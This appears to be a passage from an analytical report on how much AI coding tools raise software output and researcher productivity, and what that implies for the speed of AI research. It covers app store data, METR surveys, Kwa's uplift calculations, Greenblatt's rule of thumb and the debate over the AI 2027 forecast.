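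The number of new apps, another measure of finished software, has risen. According to Demirer and colleagues, between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month appeared in Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025. The number had reached about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. These totals can't be used to test the ceiling, because they include apps by people who might never have built one without AI.

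Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found the totals flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them, since people's time and attention didn't grow with the number of apps. Downloads are also a crude measure of value, because an app built for one small business may be very useful to it even with few downloads.

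Developers' output can also grow more than the value of their work. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported speedup was 3 times, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording (METR, 2026). METR had expected such a gap because of low-value "Cadillac tasks". The answers are self-reported, and METR's own staff, who knew how much developers had overestimated their gains in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group.

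## What the coding share implies for the speed of AI research

Much of AI research is software development, so the coding share also affects how much AI can speed up the development of better AI. The 11% to 16% found in surveys of ordinary developers may be a poor guide, because AI researchers probably spend more of their time coding. Faster coding also doesn't provide the computing power their experiments need, and someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running.

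### How researchers described their work in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organization Epoch AI, when coding assistants mostly suggested short pieces of code. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that this work took little separate time. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time. One guessed that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of coding time, so a coding share that counted only writing new code would leave out most of that person's hands-on coding.

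Owen also asked how much work an AI agent could take over if it could run well-defined experiments by itself. One researcher said 60% of their time, and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are guesses about possible savings rather than records of working hours, but the higher ones suggest that the share of time spent on hands-on coding is much larger than 16%.

All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. Two predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. Less than two years later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude models matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

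One of Owen's interviewees doubted that automating this work would help much, because writing the code for a new idea forces a researcher to notice every decision in it, and knowing those decisions helps later when something goes wrong. If this is right, some coding time is also thinking time, and a researcher who hands over the code must do that thinking another way.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

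Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July 2026 METR research note, Kwa worked out what this implies for researcher uplift, which is how many times as much research a person produces with AI as without it, given the same computing power. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. That figure is roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when Kwa asked them, not a measurement, and Kwa doesn't specify whether coding includes testing and debugging. METR asked the technical workers in its 2026 survey how they divide their time but has not analyzed their answers. Kwa also assumed at first that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI and that AI speeds up only coding.

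If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, researcher uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of the coding share: 8^0.5, or 2.83. The elasticity is unknown, but in this case it hardly matters. Code output grows by the coding speedup multiplied by the change in time spent coding. With s for the speedup, e for the elasticity and U for researcher uplift, the constant-elasticity formula gives

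growth in code = s^e / U^(e−1)

Each elasticity therefore implies a different coding speedup, and the differences nearly cancel out:

| Elasticity e | Implied coding speedup | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast. That speedup frees nearly half their day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

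The cancellation depends on the size of the increase. Writing M for the growth in code and p for the coding share, Kwa shows that moving the elasticity slightly away from 1 changes the logarithm of uplift by about

p(1−p) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (e−1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which means 7.4 times as much code. At eight times it is still only 0.08.

The eightfold increase in code also rules out strict complements (an elasticity of zero). In that case, with a 50% coding share, Amdahl's ceiling would limit growth in both code and total output to a factor of two. Kwa puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more, because a lower value would require coding to be over 23 times as fast and take up less than 17% of the day.

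### Why the extra code may be worth less

All of this assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". On GitHub, interactive agents raised lines of code by about the same factor, but releases rose by only 20%.

Kwa's first correction allows for AI speeding up routine, low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. If the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how the old coding time was split between the two.

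AI also tends to write longer code for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. The central estimate, 1.83, would shrink Anthropic's increase in code per person from 8 times to 4.4 times. Together with the correction for high-stakes code, that gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and AI was probably already writing most of the code when that rise began.

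Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. The constant-elasticity formula already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before, so a further discount is justified only if people write more of this code than the formula predicts. They may well, because coding with AI can be fun and employers may encourage it.

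Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks the note relies too heavily on one number. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that low-value code doubles the total, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. With a 50% coding share and an elasticity of 1, that implies an uplift of 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift of 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI surely helps with other work as well. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

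The coding share matters even more than these corrections. Kwa kept it at 50% throughout, but the same formula can be applied to other shares, which the note does not do. At an elasticity of 1, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding, and 1.39 if they spent 16%. Kwa's result is therefore robust to the elasticity but not to the share, and the evidence for the share is a handful of opinions.

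The uplift estimate is probably no longer robust to the choice of elasticity either. In an October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported, Anthropic said that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. With a 50% coding share, Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 6.7 at an elasticity of 1, about 3.7 at 0.5, and 12 at 2. Even the uplift of 3.7 would require coding to be about 550 times as fast. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter more likely means that the two counts cover different code, or that lines of code have become a much weaker measure of useful work.

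### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Even a large uplift speeds up research by less than its own size, because experiments also use computing power. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who works at that AI safety organization, suggested a rule of thumb:

speed of AI research and development = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

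If computing power stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the result between 1.37 and 2.07.

Costs offer a rough check on the exponents. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how strongly output responds to that input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. Using an exponent of one third would lower the 1.77 figure to 1.41. One third is probably too low here, because cost shares describe the value of hiring more people, and Greenblatt argues that making everyone faster is worth much more than adding staff.

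Better algorithms also account for only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of it to them and one third to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers work faster. The table applies both steps to an eightfold increase in code, with an elasticity of 1 and no change in computing power. The 39% is the share of time spent on hands-on coding, including testing and debugging, in surveys of ordinary developers.

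| Coding share before AI | Researcher uplift | Research and development | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 39% | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |

These figures don't account for wordy or useless code, or for AI's help with other tasks. Greenblatt's own guess in April 2026 was an uplift of about 1.55. Around the same time, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the gain in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

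### What the companies report

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent said that Mythos Preview, then its newest model, let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also doubts the absolute numbers, and notes that in February researchers had put the gain from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about two times.

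METR's survey, published in May 2026, points to smaller gains. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

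Anthropic's formal assessment, in the system card that reports Mythos Preview's tests, was that AI's effect fell "well short of" a sustained doubling in the overall pace of the company's progress. This is consistent with even Kwa's highest estimates. Under Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the speed of research and development requires an uplift of 3.5, and doubling overall progress requires 5.3. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt finds this tenfold estimate hard to believe if the observed uplift was close to four.

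By then human code review had become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company attributed to Amdahl's law. Claude was also doing work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed for it does not count as labor saved. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

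In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had taken over that 26% from people and needed no supervision, they could have used the freed time to produce 35% more. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and people might not otherwise have done some of the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The October filing's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September is weaker evidence about speed, because it leaves out how long people spent directing Claude and checking the code.

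Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt. The company attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

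The two statements may describe different periods or different standards of evidence. A gain of 10% or 20% from faster coding could also easily go unnoticed in an index of capabilities, because growth in computing power already raises research input by more than that each year. Kwa notes that AI companies' computing power triples every year, which by Greenblatt's exponents multiplies research input by 1.6.

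### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Forecasts of enormous speedups draw the sharpest disagreement over bottlenecks. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that a "superhuman coder" would make AI research 5 times as fast, a "superhuman AI researcher" 25 times, and two later milestones 250 and 2,000 times. Its median estimates of how long each step from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take without AI's help add up to more than a century, which its model shortens to a few years once AI's help is included.

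The blogger snewman objected to the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). A speedup of 25 times is possible only if at most 4% of the original work stays as slow as before, and for a speedup of 2,000 times the limit is 0.05%. AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and snewman expected some of these activities to resist automation. The forecasters had argued that AI could make up for slow work in one area by excelling in another, for example by choosing much better experiments. Snewman replied that research involves too many different activities for this to work every time, and that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only late in its development.

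Greenblatt answered that the objection was based on a misreading of the milestones. By definition, he argued, a superhuman AI researcher outperforms people at every research task that would otherwise hold up progress, so no slow human step remains. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But snewman suggested that the forecast might be too early, because a more demanding milestone should take longer to reach.

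The coding share still matters for the superhuman coder, which by definition automates only engineering. The forecast describes 30 AI agents for each human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With a 50% coding share, an elasticity of 1 and Greenblatt's exponents, research becomes 2.5 times as fast if only the agents' speed is counted, and 6.5 times as fast if they are treated as 900 times the coding labor. The forecast's fivefold speedup lies within this range. With a 16% share, the same calculation gives a speedup of only 1.35 to 1.8 times. If the share is 50% but coding and other work are strict complements, the speedup can't exceed 1.5 times. The fivefold speedup therefore requires that researchers spent much of their time coding before automation, and that code substitutes fairly well for their other work.

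Computing power is the more serious constraint on the later milestones. Epoch AI, quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, knows of no good estimate of how well research labor can replace computing power for experiments. It points to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. If that number and Greenblatt's weights held for AI research, even unlimited labor would speed up research at most 6.4 times on the same hardware, far below 25 times. A commenter on snewman's original post argued that much better judgment about experiments could make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times as useful. Such a gain would remove the limit, but the argument extrapolates far beyond the differences seen between human researchers.

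The forecast's large speedups thus require AI to learn every essential research task soon, including choosing experiments, and to get far more out of each experiment. Skeptics would be right if even a small part of the work stayed slow, or if computing power stayed hard to replace.

Evidence on AI's judgment is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

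Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's help is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or computing power. In their model, this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and believe it is rising. The estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so if engineers overestimate those gains, AI research is further from the 15% threshold than it appears.
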